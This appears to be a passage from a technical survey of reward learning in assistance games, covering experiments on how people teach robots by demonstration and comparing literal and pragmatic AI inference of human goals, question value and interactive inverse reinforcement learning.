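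The AI expects an average over many possible trajectories, but the human can usually show it only one. An expert's best trajectory can be a poor match for that average, so the rule may choose a path that no expert would take. The human wants to minimise regret, which is the reward the AI loses in deployment because its estimate of θ is wrong. Calculating regret for every candidate trajectory would take too long, so the rule uses the squared distance instead.

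### Simulated teachers on a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the rule on a navigation problem. For the first half of the time steps, the human steers a robot around a grid, starting from the middle. The robot then starts from a random position and acts alone for the second half. The reward at each point depends on how close it is to several centres, whose positions the human and the robot both know. Each centre has a weight between −1 and 1, so being near it can raise or lower the reward.

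The robot learned with Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy IRL, which models behaviour as noisily rational. The experiment compared expert demonstrations with instructive ones, using 3 features in one version and 10 in the other. In each version, the two kinds of teacher demonstrated the same 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The researchers chose η by cross-validation before play began.

In one example, the map had two areas of high reward. The expert went directly to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little more than where the maximum was. The instructive demonstration visited both areas, which gave the robot a much more accurate estimate of the whole reward function. This matters because the robot starts deployment in a random position, which may be much closer to the area the expert ignored.

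The researchers used three measures: regret; the difference between the behaviour implied by the estimated and true rewards; and the distance between the two rewards. These measures didn't correlate well with each other, so the researchers analysed each separately. Instructive demonstrations did better on all three, with F statistics above 962. An F statistic compares the variation due to the teaching method with the unexplained variation, so values this large make chance a very unlikely explanation, but they don't measure how much reward the robot gained. On the two measures other than regret, the advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10, which the researchers took as a sign that fewer features are easier to teach.

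A second experiment varied how rational the robot expected its teacher to be. Regret was lowest at an intermediate setting, for the same reasons that both extremes of β hurt learning in the office-supplies game. If the robot expects some mistakes, the human can convey a wider range of information with a demonstration.

The teachers in both experiments were computer programs. The instructive teacher had access to the exact true weights and the robot's learning method, and it used an algorithm to choose its path. The results show that this kind of teaching would help a robot that uses standard IRL, but they can't show that people would teach this way.

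### Whether people show or just do

In 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing*, ran two experiments that tested this on people. They first built a model of a person who is trying to teach. The teacher imagines an observer who watches a trajectory j, assumes the person is simply doing the task, and uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward function R. The teacher then favours the trajectories that would make this observer most confident in the true R:

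P(show j | R) = P(observer infers R | j)^α ÷ Σ P(observer infers R | j′)^α.

The teacher picks a trajectory at random when α = 0 and almost always picks the most informative one when α is large. Because this formula has no term for the reward the demonstration earns, it predicts that a teacher will sometimes go round in loops to repeat an informative move when extra steps carry little penalty.

In the first experiment, 59 people recruited online moved around a grid with three possible goals. Reaching a goal reveals which goal it was, but some routes reveal it earlier than others. If one goal is in the top right corner and another is in the bottom right, a person who goes right first could be heading for either, while a person who goes up first is probably heading for the top. Participants in the "do" group earned a bonus for reaching the correct goal, while those in the "show" group earned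 one based on how well a partner did after watching them.

For each of two goals, the researchers counted in how many of three trials participants took the more informative route. The average was 1.82 in the show group and 1.05 in the do group. The model predicted no difference for the third goal, but participants in the show group changed direction more than once in an average of 0.83 trials, compared with 0.26 in the do group. Ho and colleagues suggest that the show group was trying to signal that they were heading directly for that corner.

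The second experiment is closer to reward learning in an assistance game. The grid had white, orange, purple and cyan tiles. White tiles were always safe, and each of the other colours was either safe or lost the player 2 points when stepped on. Reaching the goal earned 10 points. Participants knew which colours were safe. The 58 people in the analysis each played all eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours. Those in the show group knew that a partner would watch them and then play on a different grid, and that the partner's points would count towards their own bonus.

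| Average per participant | Do group | Show group |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after the first | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Returns to a position already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

People in the do group took efficient routes. People in the show group took detours through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and sometimes looped back and forth where two safe colours met. These detours weren't just random, because the teaching model fitted the show group's behaviour better than a model of ordinary planning did, even when the planning model could behave more randomly.

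Ho and colleagues also ran a standard IRL algorithm on the demonstrations, which treated everyone as simply doing the task. It estimated the rewards more accurately from the show group's demonstrations. This supports the result from the 2016 grid experiment, this time with human teachers. However, the researchers had restricted the algorithm so that no tile except the goal could be worth more than zero. Without that limit, it might well have assigned a positive reward to orange tiles when someone went round in circles on them.

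The experiment leaves out the trade-off that the theorem depends on. Extra steps on safe tiles lose no points, and the two groups earned about the same total reward. In the office-supplies game, by contrast, a human with θ = 0.49 has to give up some immediate reward to inform the AI.

In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) tested a case in which teaching meant giving up points. Eighty people crossed a grid, losing 1 point for every step and 10 for landing on a red tile, and earning 50 for reaching the goal. Green tiles could throw a player over the next tile, with a 75% chance on some rounds and a 25% chance on others. Participants in the show group gained or lost 50 points depending on whether a partner could tell which kind of round it was.

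The show group jumped more often than the do group and took more jumps that could land them on a red tile. A risky jump is a good signal because only someone who expects it to work would normally try it. Even a failed jump is informative if the observer considers what the jumper was trying to do. The researchers then showed the demonstrations to other people, and the show group's demonstrations more than doubled the odds of a correct answer. The participants were teaching how the tiles worked, not what anyone wanted, but they accepted a small loss to improve a decision worth much more, as the human does in the office-supplies game.

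The same paper includes a larger analysis of what appear to be the coloured-tile demonstrations from 2016. Human observers had about 1.5 times the odds of judging a colour correctly after watching the show group. This adds evidence about learners but doesn't replicate the earlier finding about teachers.

### When people teach by doing the task well

In these experiments, the researchers told people to teach and paid them for it. Other studies found much less evidence of instructive demonstration, even under those conditions.

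In Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), *Show or Tell?*, a learner had eight seconds to move a robot around and collect objects whose point values depended on their shape and colour. A teacher could see these values. After each round, one group of teachers replayed the level while the learner watched, and another group sent written messages. The teachers' scores in the replay didn't count, and both players knew this, so a teacher could have picked up a single object to show its value or collected a bad one on purpose.

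Most teachers simply got the highest score they could. Their total scores did not differ significantly from those of people who played alone and knew all the points. When teachers scored lower, the researchers found no clear teaching strategy behind it. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in a later paper also called *Show or tell?*, found a similar pattern in a simpler version of the game. In their second experiment, 1,078 of 1,430 demonstrations (75 per cent) achieved the maximum score.

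This counts against the idea that people always adapt their demonstrations to the learner, but less strongly than it might seem. In the coloured-tile task, an efficient route to the goal can avoid a colour entirely, so the observer can't tell whether that colour is safe, whereas in the collecting game, a high-scoring teacher reveals a lot by picking up valuable objects and leaving bad ones. An expert demonstration may have been close to the best that teachers could do in eight seconds. All these experiments are consistent with people departing from efficient behaviour only when it obviously hides what the learner needs, but none tested that directly.

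The learners' results suggest that the demonstrations could have been better, at least for harder rules. In the 2023 study, the simplest rule depended on one feature, such as colour, and harder rules combined several. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one. At the intermediate level of difficulty, teachers found demonstrating easy even though their partners found it hard to learn from, so the teachers had little reason to look for a better demonstration.

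People could also teach the rules by describing them. In the first experiment of 2023, with 208 pairs who finished the game, written messages conveyed the rules more accurately than demonstrations did, and the advantage grew as the rules became more complex. A teacher could write that solid pink shapes were good, whereas a demonstrator could only collect some and hope the learner noticed what they had in common. In an assistance game, a message is another action available to the human. If the human in the office-supplies example could type "0.49", they would not need to signal their preference by choosing between staples and paperclips.

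Language, however, became much less useful when teachers could see the points but not the shapes and colours. In the 2020 study, learners who received messages from such teachers averaged 59 points, the same as people with no teacher, while learners who watched demonstrations from teachers with the same restricted view averaged 105. This matters for teaching a robot, whose sensors may not pick out the features a person would naturally mention. A demonstration can work even when the teacher doesn't know how the learner perceives the world.

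### Learning to teach a robot

The prediction that users would give instructive demonstrations applies to experienced users, but most people have never taught a robot. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Sena and Howard, 2019) reports experiments with 30 and 36 people in which teachers had difficulty giving effective demonstrations. Feedback on their teaching made it roughly 169 to 180 per cent more efficient than unguided teaching.

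*Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (2024) describes in more detail what beginners do wrong. At first, participants tended to give large movements pointing at the target, as if an extreme example would make the lesson clearer. Most of those without guidance later varied the direction of their movements but not the size, so their teaching didn't improve much. They were trying to communicate but misunderstood what the robot would learn from, and a person needs to understand the learner to compute a best response to it.

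One remedy is machine teaching, in which an algorithm works out which examples would teach the robot best and uses them to guide the person. *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021) compared guided and unguided teachers in a study of 32 people and found that guidance led to better demonstrations. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, trained beginners to teach a motor skill with only eight demonstrations. Guidance improved the robot's performance by 89 per cent on that skill and by 70 per cent on skills participants hadn't seen in training.

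The second of those figures is more relevant to value alignment. A machine-teaching algorithm needs the right answer before it can compute how to teach it. For a motor skill, a researcher can specify that answer in advance. In an assistance game only the human knows θ, so no algorithm can compute which demonstration would best convey it. But if people can practise on tasks with known answers and carry the skill over to new ones, they may be able to teach preferences that only they know. The evidence so far is about motor skills, and it is not yet known whether the same training helps people convey what they want.

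Practice can also carry over between quite different tasks. In *Investigating the Impact of Experience on a User's Ability to Perform Hierarchical Abstraction*, Moorman, Gopalan and colleagues had 28 people teach a robot arm to pack boxes, set a table, mix soil and dispense medicine. Good teaching meant breaking each task into reusable parts, so that the robot could, for example, set a table for any number of guests. After each task, participants watched a video of an expert teaching it. Over about three hours, they got better at choosing reusable parts, taught fewer redundant ones and took less time, even though each task was new to them.

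Everyone in that study had both the practice and the videos, so the results can't separate their effects. Earlier work by some of the same researchers suggests that the videos mattered, since most participants in it didn't break tasks up usefully until they saw an expert do it. Experience teaching other people didn't significantly improve the parts that participants chose. Participants never saw the robot act on what they had taught it, which would have been the most direct way to find out what it had learned incorrectly.

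## How the AI interprets actions meant to teach

If people sometimes choose actions in order to teach, an AI that treats every action as an expert demonstration will misread some of them. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* illustrates this with a robot that needs to know whether it may walk on the grass. The robot already knows that the pavement is fine, and it watches a person walk along the pavement. What it concludes depends on how far it carries this chain of reasoning:

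1. A human who ignores the robot takes any efficient route. If the grass is fine too, this person is as likely to use the grass as the pavement. If the grass is off limits, they always use the pavement.
2. A literal AI assumes that the human behaves this way. If it starts at even odds, seeing the person on the pavement raises its belief that the grass is off limits to two thirds.
3. A teaching human predicts what the literal AI would conclude. If the grass is fine, they always walk on it, because using the pavement would suggest that it isn't.
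4. A pragmatic AI expects this teaching. When it sees the person on the pavement, it becomes certain that the grass is off limits, because a teacher who was free to use the grass would have done so.

The word "pragmatic" comes from the study of language. Ho and colleagues give the example of a friend who says they ate some of the pizza in the refrigerator. The sentence would still be true if the friend had eaten all of it, but the listener infers that some is left, because a friend who had eaten all of it would have said so.

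Each AI's conclusion is right if the human behaves as that AI assumes. If the person on the pavement wasn't thinking about the robot, the pragmatic AI is certain of something that the evidence only makes more likely.

### Policies that fit each other

The chain could continue indefinitely past four steps, since the human could anticipate the pragmatic AI, and so on. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Jaime Fernández Fisac and nine colleagues looked instead for a pair of policies that further reasoning would not change. Their human follows the Boltzmann rule, but the value of each action takes into account how the AI will behave after the action changes its belief. The AI uses the resulting probabilities in Bayes' rule. Because the action values and the AI's updates depend on each other, the researchers solved for both together, working backwards from the last step of the game.

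This approach adapts research on how people teach each other, with one change. The human in the model cares about the AI's belief only because it affects the task, so they teach only when doing so helps get the task done. The model also assumes that the human can work out what the AI currently believes.

The test took place in a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Both recipes need toasted bread. Soup also needs puréed tomatoes, while salad also needs chopped spinach and chopped tomatoes. Only the robot can purée or toast. In one example, the human wants soup, but the robot at first believes they want salad. When the human waits on the second turn, the literal robot fails to work out that they want soup. The pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup. The human acts identically in both cases, so only the robot's interpretation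 explains the different outcome.

A larger comparison used four recipes and a robot that began with no preference among them:

| Human's rationality | Expert human, literal robot | Teaching human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% correct | 29% correct |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The gains are large, but the human and the robot both change between the columns, so the table can't show how much the robot's interpretation contributes. The simulated humans also behaved exactly as the pragmatic robot's model predicted.

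Malik and colleagues found a way to solve such games exactly with much less computation. Their planner leaves the human's decision rules out of the search, and they prove that it still finds the best policy. With two ingredients and three recipes, the older method took 395 seconds and theirs took 0.11. The older method ran out of memory with four recipes, while theirs solved the six-recipe game in 0.31 seconds. Their method also works when the human does not always choose the best action, provided that the human's choices depend on the values of the actions.

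Some solutions involve signals that an expert would never send. In the game where the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, the AI begins by preparing meat. A human who wants soup then prepares tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing. If each player has two turns, the pair can still make a sandwich when the human skips one, because a sandwich takes only three units of food. Soup takes four, so the AI can infer from a skipped turn that the human wants a sandwich.

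Malik and colleagues also paired humans and AIs whose assumptions didn't match. These are the success rates with four recipes for AIs that expected a perfectly rational human:

| Simulated human | Pragmatic AI | Literal AI |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches, perfectly rational | 100% | 100% |
| Teaches, noisy | 96% | 97% |
| Doesn't teach, perfectly rational | 74% | 70% |
| Doesn't teach, noisy | 36% | 38% |

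Nearly all the benefit came from the human's teaching, and whether the AI expected to be taught made little difference. The exception was a literal AI that expected a noisy human. It succeeded only about 75 per cent of the time with either kind of teacher. So in this kitchen, a literal AI could usually understand a good signal.

### The ceiling on literal inference

However, a human can't always teach a literal AI. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify a limit on what such an AI can learn from one action, even if the human is perfectly rational.

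Suppose an action is optimal both for the human's true goal and for a rival goal. A perfectly rational human who ignores the AI picks at random among the best actions. If the true goal has k best actions, the human takes this one with probability 1/k. If the rival goal has m, a human with that goal takes it with probability 1/m. An AI whose prior belief in the true goal is b then reaches a posterior of

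(b/k) ÷ (b/k + (1 − b)/m) = mb ÷ (mb + k(1 − b)).

The action multiplies the odds on the true goal by m/k and can never make the AI certain. If k and m are equal, the AI learns nothing. Assuming a more rational human doesn't help, because the formula already describes the limit of perfect rationality. In the grass example, k = 1 and m = 2, which is why the literal AI's belief stopped at two thirds. If every best action for the true goal is also a best action for the rival, the human can give clearer evidence only by doing something that looks like a mistake.

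This can leave the human unable to affect the outcome. In a block-building example, two blocks are already stacked, and the human adds one more before the AI does the same. The human wants either a low shape, with both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, with one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

| Human's block | AI's block | Reward if the human wants low | Reward if the human wants tall |
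|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

A human working alone on the low shape has to build at the side, so k = 1. For the tall shape, they could place either block first, so m = 2. If the AI's prior belief in the low shape is b, seeing a block placed at the side raises it to 2b ÷ (1 + b). The AI will add the second side block only if this updated belief is above one half, which requires b to be above one third.

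Suppose b is 0.25 and the human wants the low shape. If they build at the side, the AI's belief that they want the low shape rises only to 0.4, so it builds on top and finishes the tall shape. If they build on top, the AI becomes certain that they want the tall shape and finishes it by building at the side. The human gets the wrong shape either way. A second ambiguous action could have raised the AI's belief further, but the structure is complete before the human can move again.

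A pragmatic AI with the same prior builds the right shape. It imagines a human who is dealing with a literal AI that sometimes makes mistakes. If this literal AI follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the human expects these rewards:

| Human's block | If the human wants low | If the human wants tall |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

A human who wants the tall shape does better by building on top, because the literal AI is then certain of the goal and less likely to make a mistake. A human who wants the low shape does better by building at the side. Each goal therefore has its own action, even though a person working alone could start the tall shape equally well with either. When the pragmatic AI sees a block at the side, it concludes that the human wants the low shape and adds another block there.

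This argument works only if the imagined literal AI sometimes makes mistakes. If it always took its best action, it would finish the tall shape whatever the human did, and the human would have no reason to prefer one move over the other.

The pragmatic AI must also assume that the human responds to very small differences in value. With b = 0.25, an AI that models the human with β = 5 assigns the low shape a probability of about 0.86 after seeing a block at the side. With b = 0.01, a human who wants the tall shape gains only 0.017 by building on top, and the AI would have to assume a β of roughly 270 to consider the low shape more likely after seeing a block at the side. The human can steer the AI from any starting belief only if the AI assumes that people are perfectly rational, or very close to it.

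### When one round of reasoning is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac turn this reasoning into an algorithm, Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response. For the current state and belief, it calculates how a rational human working alone would act under each goal. It then works out what a literal AI would believe after each human action and how a noisy version of that AI would respond. Given those responses, it finds the best human action or actions for each goal, and checks two conditions:

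- No action is best for more than one goal, so every goal has its own signal.
- The signals cost nothing. After any of them, the pair can still earn as much as if the AI had known the goal from the start.

If both conditions hold, the AI looks up which goal the observed action signals and acts on that goal. Otherwise, the algorithm reports failure. Its running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions available to each player, which is about as long as planning takes when the AI already knows the goal.

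This is optimal because the AI learns the goal from one action and the pair loses no reward by signalling it. They therefore earn as much as a pair with no uncertainty, which is the most any pair can earn. Neither player can gain by changing only their own policy, so there is no need to continue the chain of reasoning past the pragmatic AI.

The conditions are strict. There can't be more goals than human actions, so a cook with four possible actions can signal at most four recipes. The office-supplies game doesn't meet this condition because θ can take any value between 0 and 1 and the human has only three outputs. It also fails because teaching can lower the reward from the human's own action. A human with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 by making one of each item. Yet teaching in that game recovers nearly all the reward that would otherwise be lost to the AI's uncertainty, so teaching can work well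 even when a game doesn't meet the conditions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave the case where one action signals several goals for later work.

They call the pragmatic AI "corrigible", meaning that the human can steer the outcome from any starting belief, and the literal one "incorrigible", meaning that the human can't. AI safety researchers more often use "corrigible" for a different property, that an AI lets people stop or change it. For validation, they computed beliefs for the block example across a range of priors and values of β, without a physical robot or human participants.

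### When the human isn't teaching

The 2017 and 2026 methods both assume that the human is teaching. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan ask what happens when the AI is wrong about this. Dragan had worked on both the 2017 and 2018 papers, so the criticism came from within the same research programme.

Their theorem ranks the four ways of pairing a human who teaches, or doesn't, with a pragmatic or a literal AI. In the block example, if a quarter of people want the low shape and the AI's prior reflects this, the average rewards are:

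| Pairing | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Pragmatic AI, human teaches | 2.00 |
| Literal AI, human teaches | 1.50 |
| Literal AI, human doesn't teach | 1.50 |
| Pragmatic AI, human doesn't teach | 1.25 |

The order of the pairings is the same in every game where both players receive the same payoff, although some pairings may tie. Three comparisons prove this. The pragmatic AI is the best response to a teaching human, so a literal AI can't do better with that human. Teaching a literal AI is, by definition, at least as good as not teaching it. The literal AI is the best response to a human who doesn't teach, so a pragmatic AI can't do better with that human. These comparisons hold even if the human teaches imperfectly.

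So mistaking a non-teacher for a teacher is at least as bad as the reverse. In the block example, someone who wants the tall shape but isn't teaching will build at the side half the time, and the pragmatic AI will then finish the low shape.

The theorem doesn't make the literal AI the better choice in general, because the pragmatic AI has the best result in the ranking when the human teaches and the worst when the human doesn't. A designer controls the AI but not the human, so the better choice depends on how many people teach. In the block example with b = 0.25, the pragmatic AI does better on average if more than a third of people teach. With b = 0.1, it does better only if more than 78 per cent do.

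Milli and Dragan then tested both AIs on the coloured-tile demonstrations from 2016, only some of which came from people who were trying to teach. Each AI had to identify the correct reward function out of eight. As the theorem predicts, a pragmatic AI learning from people who weren't teaching did significantly worse than a literal AI learning from people who were. But the literal AI also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with people who were trying to teach, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. The pragmatic AI did better when simulated teachers followed the model exactly.

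One explanation is that some people who were trying to teach didn't do it in the way the model expects. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of them, whereas the non-teaching model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of participants who were simply crossing the grid. When simulated teachers followed the teaching model only 70 per cent of the time, the pragmatic AI's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal AI's hardly changed. The pragmatic AI would still have been more accurate than the literal AI at that level, so this explanation accounts for only part of the result. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the model in ways they haven't identified, and that the literal AI is less affected by them.

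### Why a better human model may not help

Allowing for a mixture of teaching and ordinary behaviour didn't improve the pragmatic AI's guesses. The mixed model did, however, predict the actions of people trying to teach far better than a model of only teaching or only ordinary behaviour.

Milli and Dragan use a small example to show that better prediction can even make inference worse. There are two possible goals, A and B, and three actions. Only people with goal A take one of the actions, only people with goal B take another, and both kinds of people take the third. The AI is unsure of the goal only when it sees the shared action. In the data, two of the three people who take that action have goal B. The model that predicts behaviour better gives even odds in this case, while the model that predicts it worse happens to give B a probability of exactly two thirds. Over the whole data set,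 the worse predictor gives the true goals a combined probability of 0.148, against 0.125 for the better one. (The paper prints one exponent wrongly in this calculation, but the conclusion is correct.)

The example works because the AI's prior is wrong too. It treats the goals as equally likely although two thirds of the people have goal B, and the worse model's error happens to cancel this out. With the right prior, the better predictor would also be better at inference. A wrong prior can't explain what went wrong with the coloured tiles, because every participant played all eight reward functions, so the AI's even prior was correct.

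An AI could also wait for evidence of teaching before it becomes pragmatic. In *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions*, Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud (2022) tried a version of this with a program that watches a tutor draw balls from a box of mostly purple ones. After five improbable demonstrations in a row, the learner infers that the tutor is avoiding purple balls because they are useless. Of the four pairings of tutor and learner, a teaching tutor with a pragmatic learner did best. But the tutor was also a program and the task was tiny, so the result says little about how well the method would work with people.

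### Human observers

People seem to interpret demonstrations slightly better when they know the demonstrator is teaching. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) showed the coloured-tile demonstrations to new participants. Half of the 464 demonstrations came from people who were teaching. Each observer watched one demonstration and judged whether each of three colours was safe, winning 5 cents for a right answer and losing 5 cents for a wrong one. The researchers told only some observers that their partner knew they were watching and was trying to show them which colours were safe.

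The information multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.14, a much smaller effect than that of watching someone who really was teaching. It also raised observers' confidence by about 3.6 points on a 100-point scale.

In their later analysis of the experiment, Ho and colleagues found no significant sign that the information helped people when it was true and hurt them when it was false. That pattern would be expected if pragmatic interpretation were as fragile for people as it was for Milli and Dragan's AI. People may interpret teaching more flexibly than the model does, or the instruction may have made them pay more attention.

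The later analysis also included computer models of literal and pragmatic observers, whose results followed the same general pattern as the human results. This is hard to reconcile with Milli and Dragan's finding, since both analyses used demonstrations from the same experiment. However, Milli and Dragan counted whether the AI's single best guess was right about all three colours, while Ho and colleagues scored each colour separately. A learner could do well on one measure and badly on the other, but neither paper tests whether the difference in scoring explains the disagreement.

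### Accuracy and control

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer Milli and Dragan by measuring success by how much control the human has over the outcome. They argue that a pragmatic AI gives the human more control because it responds more to what the human does, however accurate its model of the human is. This holds in the block example when the prior is below one third, since anyone who knows the signal can get the low shape from the pragmatic AI, but no one can get it from the literal one.

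But the example also supports Milli and Dragan. The pragmatic AI helps people who want something it thought unlikely, but it hurts those who want what it expected and happen to do something it mistakes for a signal. This second group changes the outcome without meaning to, so their influence hardly counts as control.

To have control, a person has to know how the AI will interpret each action, and more than one code can work. Fernández Fisac et al. (2017) describe a person who presses a blue or red button to ask for a blue or red object. If the person and the AI both expect the colours to be swapped, pressing blue for red works just as well. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac suggest that people and AIs can settle on the same code by starting from how a person would act alone. This is plausible with two shapes and two moves, but they haven't tested whether people would find the code.

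The closest evidence is a pilot study by Malik and colleagues, in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots, a pragmatic one that interpreted their actions as teaching and a literal one that didn't. Participants knew which was which. Each had two turns, and there were two to five possible recipes. The pragmatic robot did significantly better with five recipes and about the same with fewer, and ten of the 12 participants preferred it. Many said they had behaved the same way with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. This suggests that some people teach whether or not the robot interprets their actions that way, which is encouraging for the pragmatic approach. But ten participants had a technical background, and all knew that the robot didn't know the recipe.

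## What the AI itself does while it is learning

The AI also acts during the learning phase, and what it does affects what it learns. It can ask a question, try something and watch the reaction, or change the situation so that the human's next choice reveals more. In an assistance game, questions are ordinary actions, and any action can serve as a question if the human's response to it depends on θ. For example, the AI can propose a plan that the human can veto.

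### What a question is worth

The value of a question is the improvement the AI expects in its later decisions, minus the cost of asking:

value = E[best expected reward after the answer] − best expected reward without asking − cost.

Suppose the AI in the office-supplies game thinks θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.8 are equally likely. If it doesn't ask the human, its best choice is to make 50 of each item, which earns 50. Making 90 of either item would earn only 45 on average. If it asks and the human answers truthfully, it can make 90 of the item the human prefers and earn 72. Asking therefore raises its expected reward by 22, minus any loss from interrupting the human.

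The same question is worth less once the AI has learned something. An AI that is 90 per cent sure that θ = 0.2 would make 90 staples and expect a reward of 66.6, so a truthful answer would add only 5.4. If interrupting the person reduces the reward by 6, the AI should ask in the first case but not in this one.

Unreliable answers are also worth less. With even odds, an answer that is right 80 per cent of the time adds 11.2 before costs. An answer that is right less than about 59 per cent of the time adds nothing, because the AI would make 50 of each whatever the human said.

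### Changing the choice the human faces

If the AI in the office-supplies game can make 70 of each item, making only staples is best only when θ is below 2/9. The AI can't tell whether θ is that low from seeing a perfectly rational human make two staples. But suppose it can adjust the human's machine so that the next choice is between two staples and seven paperclips. The human will make the staples only if 2(1 − θ) is more than 7θ, which also means that θ is below 2/9. The AI then learns from this one choice whether to make only staples, although the human is no more helpful than before.

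*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies this idea in general. At the start of each episode, the AI commits to a policy, and the human sees it and responds. The AI's policy is part of the human's environment, like the layout of a maze. By choosing its policy, the AI chooses which problem the human has to solve, and some problems reveal more of the reward function than others.

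One proof shows that for any reward function there is an environment in which the human's optimal behaviour fits only that function and versions of it that lead to the same decisions. But the right environment depends on the reward function, which the AI doesn't know. The AI can still test a guess by setting up the environment that would identify the guessed function and checking whether the human behaves as predicted. Even this relies on two strong assumptions, that the AI can create any environment and that it can observe the human's whole policy.

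The algorithm randomly picks a reward function that fits all the human's past responses, acts as if that function were correct, and uses the next response to rule out functions that no longer fit. The average loss goes to zero if the human always responds optimally and if every guessed function that leads to a bad joint plan can also lead to a human response that doesn't fit the guess.

Kleine Büning and colleagues tested the approach in a seven-by-seven maze where the human moves a cart and the AI can unlock two doors at a time. Only the human knows where the maze's three rewards are. After a few episodes, an AI that kept changing its policy lost much less reward than one that had seen only the human's response to its first policy. When the human made some mistakes, watching more runs in the same maze helped, but watching runs in new mazes helped much more. The humans were simulated, and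 the AI knew how they made decisions, except for how often they made mistakes.

### Helpers trained with an informed partner

In those experiments, the researchers specified how the AI would learn. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Training an Interactive Helper*, instead trained two neural networks together and let them develop their own way of communicating. One network, the informed agent, stood in for a person and could see which kind of object was good. The other, the helper, could not see this, and it saw no rewards during the task.

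The two moved along a strip of five cells while 20 objects appeared one after another at the ends. Collecting a good object earned 1 point and collecting a bad one lost 1. Each move by the informed agent also lost 0.1 points.

| Average per episode | Informed agent alone | With the helper |
|---|---|---|
| Actions by the informed agent | 29.48 | 3.98 |
| Reward (maximum about 10) | 5.99 | 9.29 |

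The informed agent collected the first object if it was good and stayed still if it was bad, in which case the helper inferred that the other kind was good. The helper then collected the good objects for the rest of the episode, while the informed agent mostly stopped moving. The networks had developed a learning phase followed by something like deployment, although nobody had told them when supervision should end. The two phases weren't completely separate, since the informed agent sometimes signalled again after the helper made a poor move.

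The penalty for moving explains much of this. Making about 25 fewer moves saves roughly 2.55 points, most of the 3.30-point gain. Woodward and colleagues added the penalty to make delegation easy to see, so the result shows that a learning phase can emerge when the informed player loses points for moving.

Their next paper, *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019), compares tasks with and without a penalty for each move. On a five-by-five grid with a penalty of 0.4 per move, the helper earned 3.2 of the pair's 3.6 points. Without a penalty, the informed agent had no reason to stop working once the helper understood the task, so it kept collecting objects and earned 3.3 of the pair's 4.6 points.

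The helpers in this paper also learned to look for information. When each agent could see only one cell around itself, the helper followed the informed agent until it saw which kind of object that agent collected, then collected the same kind. In another task, the helper already knew half the time whether an object was worth collecting, so the informed agent had less reason to volunteer that information. A helper that didn't know moved into the informed agent's view, which served as a question. The informed agent answered by going to look at the object and taking one more step towards it only if it was worth collecting.

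Ten people then took the informed agent's place in a fruit-collecting game, each playing 20 rounds with a trained helper and 20 without. They averaged 4.2 points with the helper and 3.8 alone, compared with 4.6 for two networks playing together. In 12 per cent of the games, the helper collected only the wrong fruit. In the rest, people and helpers did as well as pairs of networks, so the difficulty was in understanding the person, not in working alongside them. Woodward and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the helper having learned its training partner's habits, which people may not share.

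### Learning a shared code over many rounds

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues ask how quickly a human and an AI can develop a good code when neither starts with one. Their game, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, lasts T rounds. In each round, the human sees a preference θ, which may change between rounds, and acts. The AI sees the action and responds, and both see the reward. This gives the AI more information than in the standard assistance game, where it can't see the reward.

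They measure success by assistance regret, which compares what the pair earned with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same sequence of preferences. Their guarantee uses a discounted version:

assistance regret = (1 − 1/e) × (best total for a fixed pair) − (total earned).

With these algorithms, this regret grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. In the long run, the pair earns at least about 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair would. But halving the bound on average regret takes about 16 times as many rounds.

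Settling for 63 per cent keeps the computation feasible. Suppose the human's actions are button presses that do nothing except trigger a response from the AI, which has to assign one response to each button. Each response suits some preferences and not others, so the AI has to choose a set of responses that together suit as many preferences as possible. Computer scientists call this the maximum coverage problem. With 20 buttons and 100 possible responses, there are more than 10²⁰ sets to compare. Repeatedly adding the response that suits the most preferences not yet covered always achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the best coverage, and Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing any larger fraction is NP-hard.

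Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that an efficient learning algorithm with a better factor would also solve this problem, so no such algorithm exists unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The result concerns the hardest games, so a pair could still do much better in an ordinary one.

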